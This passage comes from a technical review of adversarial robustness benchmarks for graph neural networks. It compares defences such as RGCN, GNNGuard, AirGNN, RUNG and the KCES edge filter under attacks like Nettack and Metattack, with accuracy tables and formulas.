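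RGCN did much better on Squirrel and Chameleon, the two graphs with low homophily, where its misclassification rate was 8 to 13 percentage points below the GCN's. This fits its large wins on Flickr in the earlier tests. But under Nettack evasion on Squirrel, RGCN misclassified 9.6% of its targets and the GCN only 1.9%.

Noise alone probably does not explain the advantage. The model with added Gaussian noise from *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* did worse than the GCN on both graphs. On Squirrel, it misclassified 57% of targets under evasion.

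### Was RGCN properly tuned?

The benchmark is less fair to RGCN than the amount of tuning suggests. The researchers searched over RGCN's hidden size, learning rate, dropout and other general settings, but fixed γ at 0.5, β₁ at 1 and β₂ at 1.5 for all datasets. If β₁ and β₂ mean the same as in the original loss, they are 2,000 and 3,000 times the published values. A KL penalty that strong would push most variances towards 1, so the weights would differ little between neighbours.

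The poor results on citation networks are therefore weak evidence about how well RGCN can perform. However, they are consistent with the adaptive study, where Mujkanovic and colleagues used the published γ and β₁ and still found that RGCN performed only about as well as a tuned GCN.

### When a low misclassification rate means little

GNNGuard's zeros on Chameleon come from deleting every edge, as described earlier. Its results on Squirrel are also suspicious, because five of the seven attacks gave almost exactly the same rate, about 36%, at every budget and under both evasion and poisoning. If the false edges were causing the errors, a budget of five changes should do more damage than a budget of one.

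Setting aside GNNGuard's result on Chameleon, where it deletes edges, RUNG has the lowest evasion rates on the two low-homophily graphs. Ngo and colleagues name it the best defence on these graphs, but GRAND did better under poisoning. RUNG may also succeed partly for the same reason as GNNGuard. If most genuine neighbours differ from the target by more than the cutoff, RUNG ignores them, and false edges can then do little harm. Accuracy on clean data would show whether the model still learns anything useful from the graph.

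Some of these results are misinterpreted in an appendix to the study. It describes GRAND as deteriorating sharply because its misclassification rate under evasion falls from 19.1% on homophilous graphs to 3.3% on the others. A lower rate is better for the defence, although it could also mean that the model relies less on the edges. The appendix also presents RGCN's "steady" results across the two types of graph as a strength, but for the same reason they are not evidence that RGCN is stronger than GRAND or RUNG.

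### Attacks that don't suit the defence

The benchmark's crude attack also shows that optimised attacks can give a misleading picture of a model's robustness. The crude attack adds or removes an edge at random, but when adding one, it picks the best-connected node from a random sample. Under evasion on Cora, one such change caused GRAND to misclassify 34% of targets, compared with 12% to 14% for the six optimised attacks. The crude attack was also the most successful single-change attack against GNNGuard on Pubmed.

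This method does little planning, yet it beats attacks that search for the most harmful edge, probably because those attacks are generated using a GCN or a simplified GCN. Against GNNGuard, they may use their budget on dissimilar neighbours that the defence removes. Ngo and colleagues did not test fully adaptive attacks, so their ranking applies to attackers who do not know which defence is in place.

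Nodes with fewer edges were much easier to mislead, whatever the attack. In Cora, three of the strongest evasion attacks on undefended models misled 88% of targets that had one edge, 61% of those with five, 31% of those with ten and 6% of those with 14. The researchers suggest that future defences should prioritise low-degree nodes, which robust averages handle worst.

### GNNGuard and AirGNN beside RGCN

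Jia and colleagues measured accuracy on clean and attacked graphs, so their results also show what each defence costs. Their comparison includes AirGNN, which adjusts how much of a node's original features it keeps after aggregation. If x is the node's original vector and y is the aggregated one, AirGNN outputs

$$(1-\beta)\,x+\beta\,y,\qquad \beta=\max\Big(1-\frac{c}{\|y-x\|},\;0\Big)$$

where c is a constant. A small difference between x and y leaves the original vector unchanged, while a large one makes AirGNN rely more on the neighbours. This makes sense when the node's own features are abnormal, which is the problem AirGNN's designers had in mind. It is a less obvious response to false edges.

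The table gives accuracy in per cent for RGCN, GNNGuard and AirGNN, in that order. Neither GNNGuard nor AirGNN has results for Polblogs, whose nodes have no text features.

| Graph | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.9 / 78.9 / 80.1 | 72.0 / 71.0 / 72.2 | 84.7 / 84.5 / 84.9 | 39.6 / 74.3 / 75.6 |
| Random | 74.6 / 77.1 / 65.8 | 67.1 / 72.7 / 65.3 | 83.8 / 83.9 / 83.1 | 62.4 / 74.9 / 76.0 |
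| DICE | 73.6 / 75.5 / 72.2 | 66.2 / 69.0 / 67.2 | 81.4 / 82.3 / 83.1 | 47.3 / 73.6 / 73.1 |
| Min-max | 59.8 / 70.6 / 64.7 | 61.0 / 68.6 / 66.3 | 54.6 / 81.7 / 84.0 | 27.1 / 75.0 / 75.5 |
| Metattack | 51.4 / 70.8 / 63.8 | 56.8 / 64.8 / 65.2 | 46.0 / 83.4 / 84.8 | 31.7 / 75.1 / 75.9 |
| Nettack | 59.0 / 62.7 / 67.5 | 49.2 / 73.0 / 77.8 | 72.6 / 83.3 / 85.5 | 59.9 / 74.5 / 75.6 |

GNNGuard was more accurate than RGCN in all 20 comparisons on attacked graphs, and AirGNN was more accurate than RGCN in 16. Three of AirGNN's four losses came under random changes, and the fourth came under DICE on Cora. The gaps were often very large, reaching 37 points for GNNGuard and 39 for AirGNN under Metattack on Pubmed.

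Both defences cost more than RGCN on clean Cora. The GCN scored 83.7% there, so RGCN lost 0.8 points, AirGNN 3.5 and GNNGuard 4.8. Whether GNNGuard's extra cost is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Compared with RGCN on Cora, GNNGuard gives up 4.0 points on the clean graph and gains 19.4 under Metattack. It has the higher expected accuracy if the probability q of that attack satisfies

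$$q>\frac{4.0}{4.0+19.4}\approx 17\%$$

The calculation assumes a transferred attack. An attacker who knew about GNNGuard could reduce the gain and so raise the threshold.

The attacks barely affect either defence on Pubmed and Flickr. GNNGuard, for example, scores between 73.6% and 75.1% on every version of Flickr. The defences may filter out false edges very well, or they may rely mostly on node features. In another study, the edge-free model described earlier reached 84.1% on Pubmed, about the same as both defences here. On Cora, however, GNNGuard scores 70.8% under Metattack, well above the edge-free model's 62.1%, so it seems to use the remaining genuine edges there.

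The studies differ on how fast GNNGuard trains. Jia and colleagues found that it took about 43 times as long as RGCN on Pubmed, while Ngo and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds for GNNGuard and 5.5 for RGCN. Different code probably explains most of this gap. RUNG was slow even in Ngo and colleagues' study, taking about 4,300 seconds on Pubmed.

### Removing edges before training

Another option is to delete suspicious edges before any model sees the graph. The simplest filters remove edges between papers that share few words. KCES, the filter that Jia and colleagues propose, scores an edge by how much its removal changes a measure of the whole graph's complexity:

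$$\mathrm{GKC}=\frac{2\,\hat y^{\top}H^{-1}\hat y}{N},\qquad \mathrm{KC}(i,j)=\big|\mathrm{GKC}-\mathrm{GKC}_{-(i,j)}\big|$$

H records how similar each pair of nodes is after one step of aggregation, and N is the number of nodes. The labels ŷ come from grouping similar nodes automatically, so the filter needs no true labels. A lower GKC gives a tighter theoretical bound on a simplified model's test error.

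The score shows how strongly an edge affects this measure, but not whether the effect is good or bad, so the evidence for using it as a filter is experimental. After Metattack on Cora and Pubmed, deleting the highest-scoring edges first preserved or improved accuracy, deleting random edges did worse, and deleting the lowest-scoring edges first did worst. The researchers chose the share to delete from a range of 10% to 90%, so in their tests KCES removed at least a tenth of the edges even from a clean graph.

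The filter can also run before RGCN, and on Cora this generally maintained or improved accuracy. In the six-message example, deleting one of the two false edges raises a plain GCN's result from 0.33 to 0.60. RGCN reaches only 0.56 with both edges in place, even when the false neighbours have a variance of 2. If the filter instead deletes a genuine edge by mistake, the GCN's result drops from 0.33 to 0.20.

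In this example, using RGCN after the filter improves on the filter alone only if the remaining false neighbours have high variances. With one false edge left, the GCN gives 0.60, while RGCN gives 0.56 if the false neighbour's variance is 0.2 and 0.70 if it is 2.
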